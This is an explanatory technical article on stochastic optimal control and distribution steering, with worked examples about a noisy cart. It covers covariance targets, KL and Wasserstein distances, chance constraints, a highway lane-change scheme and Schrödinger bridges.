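# Stochastic optimal control and distribution steering for safe autonomous systems

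## Controlling a system that is subject to noise

Stochastic optimal control is the branch of control theory that deals with randomly disturbed systems, such as a spacecraft descending towards its landing site, a car in a crosswind, or a tiny mechanical resonator that jitters with heat. The designer has a model of how the system responds to commands and knows the statistics of the disturbance, but not its next value. The task is to find the control rule that minimizes the average value of a cost function.

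Distribution steering is a newer part of the subject. The designer specifies the probability distribution that the system should have at a given time, for example one centred on the landing site with a spread of ten metres, and computes the control rule that produces it with the least effort. The idea grew out of work that Robert Skelton and co-workers began in the 1980s on which spreads a controller can maintain indefinitely. The version with a deadline came much later. In *Optimal steering of a linear stochastic system to a final probability distribution*, Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2014) gave the first readily computable solution for taking a general linear system from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to another in a set time.

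### State, control, noise and policy

The *state* $x$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and velocity. The *control* $u$ is whatever the designer can set, such as a force or a steering angle. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and control into the next state, and the *noise* $w$ is the part of the motion that nobody chooses. In the linear model, time advances in steps $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ and

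$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + D\,w(k).$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the state evolves without control or noise, $B$ determines how commands change the state, and $D$ determines where the noise enters and how strongly. *Optimal Covariance Steering for Discrete-Time Linear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Rapakoulias and Tsiotras, 2022) uses this model with zero-mean noise that is independent of the current state and control. Each noise component has unit variance, so $D$ alone sets the noise's strength.

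The continuous-time form is

$$dx = (Ax + Bu)\,dt + B\,dw.$$

Here $w$ is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion. Its change over any interval of $h$ seconds is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $h$, and changes over separate intervals are independent. $B$ appears twice because, in the 2014 paper of Chen and colleagues, noise and control enter through the same channels, as when a particle feels both random forces and an applied force. The controller can therefore act in every direction that the noise does. This need not hold in the discrete model above, which has a separate $D$.

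A *feedback policy* is a rule that sets the control $u$ from the observed state. The controller picks $u$ after seeing the current state and before the next disturbance arrives. An open-loop plan instead fixes the whole sequence of commands at the start.

One small example will serve for much of what follows. A cart runs on a straight line with a wall somewhere along it. Its state is a single number, the position in metres, and the control sets its velocity directly:

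$$dx = u\,dt + dw, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1 \text{ second}.$$

The cart's starting position is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 m². If the controller does nothing, the noise adds another 1 m² of variance over one second, so its final position has variance 2 m², a standard deviation of about 1.4 m.

### How the mean and the covariance move

For a random state the two most useful summaries are the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$. The covariance is a matrix with the variance of each state variable on its diagonal; the other entries record how pairs of variables move together. For a linear system, designers usually write the policy as

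$$u = K(x - \mu) + v,$$

where $v$ is a schedule of commands prepared in advance and the gain matrix $K$ multiplies the deviation from the mean. Both may change from step to step. Substituting this into the dynamics and averaging gives

$$\mu(k+1) = A\,\mu(k) + B\,v(k),$$

$$\Sigma(k+1) = (A+BK)\,\Sigma(k)\,(A+BK)^{\mathsf T} + DD^{\mathsf T}.$$

To derive the second line, we subtract the equation for the mean from the dynamics, which shows that the deviation $e = x - \mu$ obeys $e(k+1) = (A+BK)\,e(k) + D\,w(k)$. We then multiply each side by its own transpose and average. The cross terms vanish because the noise is independent of the state, leaving the two terms above. This derivation does not require Gaussian noise, but if the noise and the starting state are both Gaussian, the state stays Gaussian, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe its distribution completely.

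The schedule $v$ appears only in the first equation and the gain $K$ only in the second, so the designer can steer the mean and shape the covariance separately. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal policy separates in the same way, provided that no limit on the probability of leaving some region couples the two problems. Feedback cannot reduce the final covariance below $DD^{\mathsf T}$, because the last noise term enters after the last control has acted.

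In continuous time the covariance follows the differential equation

$$\dot\Sigma = (A+BK)\Sigma + \Sigma(A+BK)^{\mathsf T} + BB^{\mathsf T}.$$

A simple policy for the cart is $u = -\kappa x$, which drives it back towards zero at a speed proportional to its distance from zero. The variance equation becomes $\dot\Sigma = -2\kappa\Sigma + 1$. At $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, feedback removes spread exactly as fast as the noise adds it, and the variance stays at 1 m² for the whole second. At $\kappa = 1$, the variance falls to 0.57 m² by the end of the second, but the control effort (the mean of $u^2$, integrated over the second) is nearly three times as large. The constant gain is used here only for illustration. The gain that achieves a given final variance with the least effort changes during the second, and the section on exact solutions derives it.

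### Densities of any shape

Suppose the policy sends the cart right whenever it is right of zero and left whenever it is left of zero. The distribution soon has two peaks, and a mean and a variance no longer describe it. The general tool is the Fokker–Planck equation, after Adriaan Fokker and Max Planck, who described it in 1914 and 1917. It governs the whole probability density $p(x,t)$, and for the cart it reads

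$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial (u\,p)}{\partial x} + \frac12 \frac{\partial^2 p}{\partial x^2}.$$

The total probability is always one, but the density at a point can change for two reasons. The first term describes transport, in which the control carries probability along the line and the density rises wherever more flows in than out. The second describes diffusion, in which noise spreads probability from denser places to emptier ones, as heat spreads along a metal bar.

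Each run of the cart is random, but the Fokker–Planck equation is deterministic, so the starting density and the policy determine the density at every later time. It is therefore reasonable to treat the density itself as the state to be controlled. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon observe in their review, *Optimal Transport in Systems and Control*, that distribution steering then becomes a standard optimal control problem with a fixed start and end, except that the state is a function and so has infinitely many dimensions. Representing the density on a grid takes a number of cells that grows exponentially with the number of the system's state variables, which is a good reason to use means and covariances whenever the system permits it.

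### Expected cost and the classical regulator

Since the same policy costs more on an unlucky run than on a lucky one, the designer needs a single figure to minimise. The usual choice is the *expected cost*, the average over all the noise that might occur:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big(x(k)^{\mathsf T} Q\,x(k) + u(k)^{\mathsf T} R\,u(k)\Big) + x(N)^{\mathsf T} Q_f\,x(N)\right].$$

$Q$ weights deviations from zero along the way, $Q_f$ weights the deviation at the end, and $R$ weights effort. The main alternative, mentioned in lecture notes from Caltech, is to minimise the cost under the worst disturbance instead of the average cost.

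Linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise together make up the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, the most thoroughly studied problem in stochastic control. The solution runs backwards in time. At the final step the cost of each state is simply $x^{\mathsf T} Q_f x$. One step earlier, the controller weighs the effort it spends now against the expected cost of wherever it will land. The best achievable cost from there on turns out to be quadratic again, $x^{\mathsf T} P x$ plus a constant, so the same calculation repeats all the way to the start. The resulting policy is $u(k) = K(k)\,x(k)$ with

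$$K(k) = -\big(R + B^{\mathsf T} P(k+1) B\big)^{-1} B^{\mathsf T} P(k+1) A,$$

and a recursion known as the Riccati equation supplies the matrices $P$. When the sensors are noisy too, the full LQG controller puts a Kalman filter in front, as Chen and Tomizuka, in *Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, explain; the filter produces the best running estimate of the state, and the feedback acts on that.

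Feedback can greatly reduce the average cost of controlling a noisy system. In *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Lall simulates a randomly chosen system with five state variables and two controls over 30 steps. The average cost is 442.0 with no control and 423.7 with an open-loop plan computed from the starting state as if there were no noise. The optimal feedback policy reduces it to 224.2. An imaginary controller that knows all the future noise would have a cost of 137.6, so a good part of the optimal policy's cost comes from not knowing that noise.

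Lall calls it strange that the gains $K$ do not depend on the strength of the noise. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as it would without noise. This is convenient for computation, but it is a warning for anyone who cares about the spread. Suppose the cart minimises $\mathbb{E}\big[\int_0^1 u^2\,dt + q\,x(1)^2\big]$, where $q$ weights its final distance from zero. The final variance is then $(2+q)/(1+q)^2$, which is 0.75 m² for $q = 1$ and 0.24 m² for $q = 4$. If the variance of the noise is four times as large and $q$ stays at 4, the same gains are still optimal for this cost, but the final variance rises to 0.84 m².

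With several state variables, the cost specifies the spread even less precisely. The average of $x^{\mathsf T} Q x$ equals $\mu^{\mathsf T} Q \mu + \operatorname{tr}(Q\Sigma)$, so the covariance enters only through one weighted sum of its entries. An elongated distribution of outcomes and a round one can incur the same penalty, even if only the elongated one reaches the wall.

The classical regulator therefore penalizes deviation without prescribing a particular spread. A designer who wants a variance of 0.25 m² has to guess weights, compute the covariance and guess again. Covariance steering instead takes the final covariance as a requirement and solves for the terminal weight. According to a theorem in *Finite-Horizon Covariance Control of Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2017), an LQG controller that ends with the required covariance also solves the steering problem.

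### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

Distribution steering also needs a way to compare distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, is the one that recurs most in its theory. For densities $p$ and $q$ of two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The logarithm measures how strongly an outcome $x$ favours $P$ over $Q$ as its source, and the integral averages this over outcomes drawn from $P$. The result is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $P$ gives positive probability to a set of outcomes that has zero probability under $Q$.

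For Gaussians the integral has a closed form, which *Kernel Wasserstein Distance* (2019) gives for any number of dimensions. In one dimension, with equal means and variances $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$, it reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_Q^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_P^2}\right).$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the cart's final position under the gain $\kappa = 0.5$, with variance 1 m², and let $Q$ be its distribution without control, with variance 2 m². The divergence is $\tfrac12(0.5 - 1 + 0.693) \approx 0.097$. This is small enough that an observer who saw only final positions would need about 24 runs before the evidence for feedback reached, on average, odds of ten to one. Reducing the final variance under control to 0.25 m² would raise the divergence to 0.60.

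KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) notes that, even between Gaussians, it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the cart example changes the divergence from 0.097 to 0.153, so the order of the arguments matters whenever KL divergence appears in a problem statement. The triangle inequality requires that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but the divergence from a variance of 1 to a variance of 4 is 0.318, while the two stages from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 add up to only 0.193.

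### Why the noise rules out absolute safety

A Gaussian density falls off very fast with distance from its mean but never reaches zero. After one second without control, the cart has a 1.7% chance of being more than 3 m to the right of zero, about a one in 5,000 chance of being more than 5 m to the right, and less than a one in a trillion chance of being more than 10 m to the right. Feedback with $\kappa = 1$ cuts the probability for 3 m to about 3 in 100,000. No linear feedback can reduce it to zero, and neither can any other policy with a limit on how hard it can push.

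Paulson, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, point out that unbounded noise almost surely drives the state out of any bounded region eventually. No controller can therefore guarantee that the system never touches the wall. *Stochastic model predictive control with bounded control inputs* (2009) concludes that under such noise, hard limits on the state "do not make sense" unless the designer is prepared to relax them when they fail.

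Real gusts have finite strength, so one can assume a largest disturbance and plan for everything up to it, as a large literature on robust control does. Paulson and colleagues object that engineers often cannot determine this bound precisely, and that a controller designed for the worst case gives up performance to guard against events that rarely happen. The first problem seems more serious for safety. If the assumed bound is too low, the guarantee fails when a disturbance exceeds it, which is when the guarantee is needed, and the method does not estimate how likely that is.

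With unbounded noise, the designer instead sets a permitted probability of violation, for example that the cart may hit the wall in at most one run in a thousand. Control theorists call this a chance constraint. Limits on the control are harder to relax. The policy $u = -\kappa x$ commands speeds that grow without limit as the cart moves further out, but the motor can never exceed its maximum speed. *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2026) therefore treats the two kinds of limit differently. It allows the state to break its limits with a set probability, but builds the motor's saturation into the system model so that the controller never relies on a command the motor cannot carry out.

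## Choosing the distribution the system should have

Because noise rules out certainty, the designer must choose what distribution the system should have. For the cart, the designer could require a final position with mean zero and a standard deviation of exactly half a metre, or of at most half a metre, or could require a spread that stays constant all day. Each requirement is a different mathematical problem, and some are harder to meet than others.

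### Exact targets and upper bounds

The strictest specification fixes the whole final distribution, and the controller is designed to produce it with the least effort. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2015) proved in *Optimal control of the state statistics for a linear stochastic system* that for a continuous-time linear system with constant matrices, feedback can produce any Gaussian target by any deadline if the system is controllable, meaning that without noise some command could take it from any state to any other. The exception is a target with zero variance, because the effort can grow without limit as the target narrows. For the cart, the minimum control effort is 1.4 m²/s for a final standard deviation of 50 cm, 4.6 for 10 cm and 9.2 for 1 cm.

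The target distribution can have more than one peak. *Schrodinger Bridges and Density Steering Problems for Gaussian Mixtures Models in Discrete-Time* (2026) covers start and end distributions that are Gaussian mixtures (weighted sums of Gaussians). A target of this kind could describe a vehicle that should end up on either side of an obstacle but not in the middle.

A spread smaller than the target is often acceptable. The designer can then replace $\Sigma(N) = \Sigma_f$ with the inequality $\Sigma(N) \preceq \Sigma_f$, which requires the variance in every direction to be no larger than the target's. If the target has a standard deviation of 10 m in all directions, a distribution with standard deviations of 3 m and 12 m along its two axes fails, even though it covers a much smaller area. *Minimum Variance and Covariance Steering Based on Affine Disturbance Feedback Control Parameterization*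 (Bakolas, 2020) describes the bound as setting a minimum acceptable accuracy.

The inequality also made computation easier. The equality constraint is not convex, so a solver may find a policy that is only locally optimal. *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints* (2018) therefore relaxes it to a bound. *Covariance Control of Discrete-Time Gaussian Linear Systems Using Affine Disturbance Feedback Control* (2021) cautions that the bound may not be adequate when the designer wants equality, as when a group of drones should spread out over a field. *Discrete-time Optimal Covariance Steering via Semidefinite Programming* (2023) handles both forms with convex optimization, so designers can now choose the form that fits their goal. For a single machine near people, the bound seems the better default, because an exact target can make a controller add spread, as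 the section on exact solutions explains.

Bakolas also considers the case where the designer cannot specify a good final covariance, or cannot tell whether a limited motor could reach it. The designer can instead limit the control effort and minimize the sum of the final variances. For the cart, a limit of 1.4 m²/s gives a final standard deviation of half a metre.

### Holding a distribution indefinitely

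A stationary target has no deadline. The controller must keep the distribution constant, so the covariance equation from the previous section has to balance:

$$(A+BK)\Sigma + \Sigma(A+BK)^{\mathsf T} + BB^{\mathsf T} = 0.$$

For the cart, the policy $u = -\kappa x$ holds the variance at $1/(2\kappa)$. Halving the variance doubles the mean of $u^2$ needed to maintain it.

With more state variables, a controller can reach some covariances at a given moment but cannot hold them. Suppose the motor sets the cart's acceleration instead of its velocity, so that $dx = v\,dt$ and $dv = u\,dt + dw$. The top-left entry of the balance equation reduces to $2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,v) = 0$. If position and velocity were positively correlated, carts on the right would tend to be moving right, and the spread of positions would grow. The motor acts only on velocity, so it cannot cancel this growth directly. When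 the correlation is zero, the policy $u = -(\sigma_v^2/\sigma_x^2)\,x - v/(2\sigma_v^2)$ maintains any positive variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_v^2$.

Chen and colleagues draw an analogy with a noiseless system, which can pass through any state but can rest only at some. They suggest applications such as oscillators subject to thermal noise and the "active cooling" of instruments that measure gravitational waves.

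### Penalties on distance from the target

Under a hard constraint, a target that the controller cannot reach leaves the problem without a solution. A penalty avoids this. Balci and Bakolas (2020), in *Covariance Steering of Discrete-Time Stochastic Linear Systems*, add a penalty $\lambda\,\varphi(\rho_N, \rho_d)$ to the expected control effort and minimize the total. Here $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses, $\rho_N$ is the distribution the system reaches, $\rho_d$ is the desired one, and $\varphi$ is either the KL divergence or the squared *Wasserstein distance*

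$$W^2(\rho_1,\rho_2) = \inf\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x_1 - x_2\|^2.$$

The infimum is over all joint distributions with $x_1 \sim \rho_1$ and $x_2 \sim \rho_2$. Each joint distribution is a plan for moving the probability mass of $\rho_1$ to form $\rho_2$, and $W^2$ is the mean squared distance the mass moves under the best plan. Between two Gaussians on a line, $W^2$ equals $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$, so the cart's final distributions with variances of 1 and 2 m² are 0.41 m apart. Unlike KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and stays finite when the two distributions do not overlap.

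The two measures can rank the same errors differently. For example, a car's target distribution might have a standard deviation of 0.2 m across the lane and 2 m along it. If the actual distribution has the same shape but its mean is off by half a metre, the KL divergence is 3.1 when the error is sideways and 0.03 when it is lengthwise, while $W^2$ is 0.25 m² in both cases. KL divergence measures an error relative to the tolerance in that direction, which is probably what the car's designer wants.

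A penalty also means guessing weights again. If the cart's target is a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the penalty is $W^2$ with weight $\lambda$, the optimal standard deviation is 0.64 m for $\lambda = 10$ and 0.52 m for $\lambda = 100$. *Discrete-Time Maximum Likelihood Neural Distribution Steering* (Rapakoulias and Tsiotras, 2024) uses a KL penalty to train neural-network policies and reports the remaining Wasserstein distance, which ranges from 0.18 to 1.56 over four simulated examples. In an example with four state variables, the distance is 1.12, while a distribution concentrated entirely at the target's mean would be only 1.26 away. The paper computes these distances from samples, so some of the gap may be sampling error, but with a soft target, the distribution reached clearly needs to be checked afterwards.

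Balci and Bakolas could find only locally optimal policies for either penalty. *Exact SDP Formulation for Discrete-Time Covariance Steering with Wasserstein Terminal Cost* (2022) later reformulated the Wasserstein version as an equivalent convex program, so globally optimal policies can be found for linear systems.

### Averages over time

A robot searching a forest for a missing person has no particular place to be at a particular moment. What matters is how it divides its time. *Ergodic control* therefore steers a single trajectory so that the fraction of time it spends in each region $R$ approaches the probability that the target $q$ assigns to that region:

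$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbf{1}[x(t)\in R]\,dt \;\to\; q(R) \quad\text{as } T \to \infty.$$

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ergodic control with distribution steering, which controls the spread of possible states at one instant and assumes that the system is random. Ergodic control also works for a system without noise. If a cart shuttles predictably between two stations, the distribution of its positions over time has two peaks, although an observer who knows the timetable always knows where it is. The two kinds of distribution can coincide. Under the policy that holds the noisy cart's variance at 1 m², its positions over a long run have the same distribution as its possible positions at one instant.

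The time-average does not depend on the order of visits, so Sun and colleagues advise against ergodic control for tasks such as a hand-off in which two robots must meet at the same moment. They also warn that it can drive robots into dangerous places, because it steers them toward areas they have visited too little. They address this by adding separate safety constraints to the planning.

### One uncertain machine or many machines

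A density can describe an engineer's uncertainty about one spacecraft or the actual locations of the members of a swarm. *Density Control, Covariance Steering, and Optimization over Distributions* (Chen, 2021) lists missile guidance and spacecraft landing as examples of the first use and formations as an example of the second. *Finite Horizon Density Control for Static State Feedback Linearizable Systems* (2019) explains that the same equations apply to both because mass is conserved, meaning that no machines or probability are created or lost along the way.

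The practical meaning of a tail depends on whether the distribution describes one cart or many. If the target puts 0.1% of the probability beyond the wall, a single cart has a one in a thousand chance of being there. Among 1,000 independent carts, an average of one will be beyond the wall, and the chance of at least one is 63%.

A swarm also only approximates its density. *Velocity Field Generation for Density Control of Swarms using Heat Equation* (2017) defines the density for an infinite number of agents and treats a real group as a finite set of samples from it. If one gust pushes all the carts the same way, the samples are no longer independent, and the group can be off target even though each cart's distribution is correct. A correct density does not keep the machines from colliding, either. *Density control of interacting agent systems* (2021) notes that earlier methods did not explicitly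 model collision avoidance, and *Maximum Principle of Optimal Probability Density Control* (2025) lets each agent's reward depend on where the others are. A later section covers tests on groups of robots.

### Where targets come from

The clearest source of a target distribution is a hand-over. Suppose a gripper takes over from the cart after one second, can reach 1 m either way, and may miss once in a thousand runs. For a Gaussian centred on the gripper, 3.29 standard deviations must fit within 1 m, so the target standard deviation is at most 0.30 m. The same arithmetic applies if a camera takes over and must have a marker in its field of view. Chen and colleagues regard manufacturing and quality control, where tolerances are routine, as natural applications.

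The target distribution can also depend on how a sensor works. Sun and colleagues describe an underwater robot that locates objects by generating a weak electric field and measuring disturbances in it, a technique that works only at close range. The robot's target was based on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of a reading changes with the object's position. This sends the robot to places near the object's estimated position where a reading would be most informative, which may not be the object's most likely position. Of the methods compared, only this one found the objects in every trial.

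Clear cases like these may be the exception. Sun and colleagues write that the ergodic-control literature has largely overlooked how to specify the target distribution, and that the choice remains mostly heuristic. Bakolas acknowledges a similar problem with choosing the final covariance.

### A target computed from traffic forecasts

*Prediction and Optimal Feedback Steering of Probability Density Functions* (Haddad, Caluya and colleagues, 2020) derives the target distribution from a forecast of danger. Its example is a car on a three-lane highway with six others around it. Each car's state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. The controlled car starts with a probability density for its own state and one for each neighbour's.

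The car first forecasts all seven densities two seconds ahead, assuming that every car keeps to its lane and roughly to its speed. It draws 200 samples from each density and moves them forward using the equations of motion. An additional equation updates the density at each sample, so the method needs no grid. The car then uses the forecast positions to compute the probability of a collision if it stays in its lane, and compares this with the gaps in the neighbouring lanes.

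A gap qualifies only if its expected length is more than 8 m, twice the distance between a car's axles. For each qualifying gap, the scheme constructs the *Wasserstein barycentre* of the cars in front and behind, which is the density $\rho$ that minimizes $\tfrac12 W^2(\rho,\rho_{\text{front}}) + \tfrac12 W^2(\rho,\rho_{\text{back}})$. If both cars' states were known exactly, this would be the point halfway between them, in speed as well as position. The scheme then computes the probabilities that a car with this density would hit the car in front and the car behind, and picks the gap where the larger of the two is smallest. The barycentre in that gap becomes the target. A feedback policy, found by solving the Schrödinger bridge problem that the next section introduces, steers the car's density to the target with the least mean squared acceleration.

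Haddad and colleagues tested the scheme in one simulated scenario. The controlled car was travelling at 22 m/s, 9 m behind a car travelling at 18 m/s. The forecast showed that staying in lane was unsafe and a gap on the right was the best option. The policy computation converged in 73 iterations, and the car's density moved into the gap within the two seconds.

The scheme finds the safest gap available, but that gap may still be unsafe. A rough calculation from the published starting values gives a target gap of about 13 m between the other cars' reference points, assuming those cars hold their average speeds. Each car is at least 4 m long, so a car in the middle of the gap would have less than 2.5 m of clear road in front and behind at 19 m/s.

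Reaching the middle of the gap is harder still, because it will be about 51 m from where the car starts. The car must average almost 26 m/s, although it begins at 22 m/s and has to finish at 19 m/s. The least-effort manoeuvre starts with an acceleration of about 14 m/s² and ends with braking at about 17 m/s². Even the manoeuvre with the lowest possible peak acceleration exceeds 10 m/s², roughly the limit of road tyres on dry asphalt. The forecasts assume that cars accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², but the steering problem penalizes acceleration without capping it.

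The target's spread is also questionable. In one dimension, the standard deviation of a barycentre of two Gaussians is the average of theirs, so greater uncertainty about the neighbouring cars widens the car's target distribution. In the simulation, the car's sideways standard deviation starts at 0.7 m and its two neighbours' at 2.7 m and 2.3 m, in lanes 3.7 m apart. Lane-keeping may reduce these values over two seconds, but an upper bound on the spread would suit the purpose better than an exact match.

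The scheme uses its collision probabilities to choose a gap but does not limit the probability of collision during the lane change itself. Haddad and colleagues leave emergency braking and aborted lane changes to a separate, faster safety layer, which they did not simulate.

### The specification problem

Unlike a weighted cost, a target distribution specifies the spread explicitly. Under a weighted cost, stronger noise can widen the cart's spread unnoticed, because the same gains remain optimal. With a specified variance, the designer would have to recompute the gains, and a test would reveal a failure to do so. A thousand runs are enough to measure a standard deviation to within about 2%. Such tests are worthwhile even after a careful computation. *Data-Driven Covariance Steering with Output Feedback* (2026) shows that a controller designed from an estimated model would satisfy its covariance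 bound if the estimates were exact, but that estimation errors void the guarantee.

Someone still has to choose the right target. If the cart carries a load on a rope and the target covers only the cart's position, the controller can meet the target perfectly while the load swings into the wall. Rewards for learned models can go wrong in the same way, as a later section describes.

A target can also cover the right variables and still permit harm. If the cart exactly meets a target standard deviation of 1 m and a person stands 3 m to the right, the cart reaches the person in one run out of 740, or about 39 times in an eight-hour shift of one-second runs.

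Distance penalties protect only weakly against this. Suppose 99.9% of runs match the target distribution and the other 0.1% end in a tight cluster around 5.5 m to the right. The Wasserstein distance from the target is then less than 0.2 m and the KL divergence is less than 0.02. Yet the probability of ending more than 5 m to the right is about 3,500 times its value under the target.

The designer can constrain the tail separately. *Optimal Covariance Control for Stochastic Systems Under Chance Constraints* combines a target for the final mean and covariance with a limit on the probability of leaving a permitted region. These two requirements can conflict if the target must be met exactly. For example, if the standard deviation must be exactly 1 m, no controller can keep the probability of reaching the person below one in a thousand. If 1 m is only an upper bound, the controller can meet both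 requirements by reducing the standard deviation to 0.97 m.

This answers the objection about tails only for dangers that the designer has listed. It does not cover the load on the rope, or a person standing where the designer expected nobody. Someone must also decide what probability of hitting a person is acceptable, which cannot be derived from control theory. Checking the result is harder too. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a hit. For rarer events, the designer has to rely on the tail of the noise model, the part with the least data to support it.

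## Schrödinger bridges: reaching the target with the least change

Many feedback policies can bring the cart to the same target distribution, but they differ in effort and in how the cart behaves on the way. The standard way to choose among them developed from a physics problem that Erwin Schrödinger presented to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in March 1931.

### A cloud of particles in an unlikely place

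Chetrite, Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger (2021), in *E. Schrödinger's 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*, translate the argument, which begins with a single diffusing particle. An observer finds it at $x_0$ at time 0 and at $x_1$ at time 1. An assistant saw it at some time $t$ in between but did not report where. Schrödinger imagines repeating the experiment many times and keeping only the runs that end at $x_1$. Among those runs, the density of the position at time $t$ is

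$$w(x,t) = \frac{g(x-x_0,\,t)\;g(x_1-x,\,1-t)}{g(x_1-x_0,\,1)},$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the Gaussian density of a free particle's displacement after time $t$. If the uncontrolled cart is at zero at the start and again one second later, its position halfway through has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Probabilists now call this pinned motion a Brownian bridge.

Schrödinger then considers a large cloud of particles whose final distribution differs from what diffusion predicts. He takes this very unlikely outcome as given and asks how the particles most probably got there.

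A box with two halves shows what is at stake. Suppose a draught makes particles drift leftwards, so that in one second a particle on the left stays there with probability 0.8 and a particle on the right crosses to the left with probability 0.4. If 500 particles start in each half, about 600 should end up on the left. Someone counts 750. The extra 150 could have come from either half, in many combinations:

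| Start and end | Expected | Only the right half deviates | Most probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 400 | 400 | 450 |
| Left, right | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Right, left | 200 | 350 | 300 |
| Right, right | 300 | 150 | 200 |

To compare such explanations, Schrödinger multiplies the probability of the individual moves by the number of ways of assigning them to particles. By that count, the last column is more than $10^{14}$ times as probable as the one before it. He shows that the winner always has the form

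$$c_{kl} = g_{kl}\,\psi_k\,\phi_l,$$

where $c_{kl}$ is the number of particles that go from cell $k$ to cell $l$, $g_{kl}$ is the ordinary probability of that move, and $\psi_k$ and $\phi_l$ are correction factors for the start and the end. In the box, the factor for ending on the left is 2.25 times the factor for ending on the right, and this ratio is the same for both starting halves.

### The problem in terms of KL divergence

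The modern version replaces the cloud with a probability distribution over whole paths. Let $Q$ be the distribution of paths under the reference process, which is the motion without steering, and let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ be the required start and end distributions. The *Schrödinger bridge* is the path distribution $P$ that solves

$$\min_P\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x(0)\sim\rho_0,\;\; x(1)\sim\rho_1.$$

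Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2020), in *Stochastic Control Liaisons*, explain why this answers Schrödinger's question. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that $N$ independent particles look like samples from a different distribution shrinks roughly as $e^{-ND}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between that distribution and their own. The most probable explanation is therefore the one with the smallest divergence. In the box, the smallest divergence is 0.059, so the probability of counting 750 particles on the left is on the order of $e^{-59}$.

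The divergence between two path distributions splits into two parts. The first compares how often each pair of start and end points occurs, and the second compares the motion between those points, averaged over the pairs. The constraints do not restrict the motion between the endpoints, so the bridge follows the same motion as the reference process between any given start and end, which makes the second part zero. This leaves only the pairing of starts with ends to choose.

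Léonard (2014), in *A Survey of the Schrödinger Problem*, shows that the problem has at most one solution, because KL divergence is strictly convex. Under mild technical conditions, a solution exists exactly when at least one pairing has finite divergence from the reference. Schrödinger had assumed that a solution exists, "except perhaps for very tricky choices" of the two distributions.

### Why the least change is also the least effort

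A controller influences the distribution of paths indirectly, by applying forces or setting speeds, and this effort uses fuel. Girsanov's theorem relates the change in the path distribution to the control effort by comparing the probability of a path with and without an added drift.

One short step of the cart's motion is enough to see how. Over $h$ seconds without control, the displacement is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $h$. With control $u$, the mean becomes $uh$ and the variance stays the same. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, which gives $(uh)^2/(2h) = u^2h/2$. Adding up all the steps and averaging over runs gives

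$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1 u(t)^2\,dt.$$

The steered cart and the reference cart start with the same distribution, so the divergence has no extra term for the start. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as minimizing the expected control effort. Reducing the cart's final standard deviation to 50 cm takes an effort of 1.4 m²/s, so the steered paths have a divergence of 0.7 from the unsteered ones.

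The argument also covers alternatives that no controller could produce. A process with stronger or weaker noise has infinite divergence from the reference, because an observer could measure the noise strength exactly from the jitter of a single continuous path. Every alternative with finite divergence differs from the reference only in its drift, which is what the control changes.

All this depends on noise and control entering through the same channels. If a motor pushes in a direction where the noise never acts, even a tiny push produces motion that the reference process could not, so the divergence is infinite. If the noise acts where the motor cannot, the controller may be unable to produce the bridge. Chen, Georgiou and Pavon (2015), in *Optimal mass transport over bridges*, also solve the minimum-effort problem when the channels differ, for linear systems with Gaussian initial and target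 distributions, and report that a controllable system can still reach the target. The policy then uses the least effort, but it can no longer be interpreted as the least change from the reference.

### Two functions and a drift

To find the best pairing, one minimizes the divergence with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Let $p(x,y)$ be the reference density for moving from $x$ to $y$ in one second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the logarithm of the joint density of start and end, minus $\log p(x,y)$, is a function of $x$ plus a function of $y$. The joint density is therefore

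$$\pi(x,y) = \hat\varphi(x)\,p(x,y)\,\varphi(y),$$

the continuous version of Schrödinger's $g_{kl}\psi_k\phi_l$. Requiring the correct start and end distributions gives the *Schrödinger system*:

$$\hat\varphi(x)\int p(x,y)\,\varphi(y)\,dy = \rho_0(x), \qquad \varphi(y)\int p(x,y)\,\hat\varphi(x)\,dx = \rho_1(y).$$

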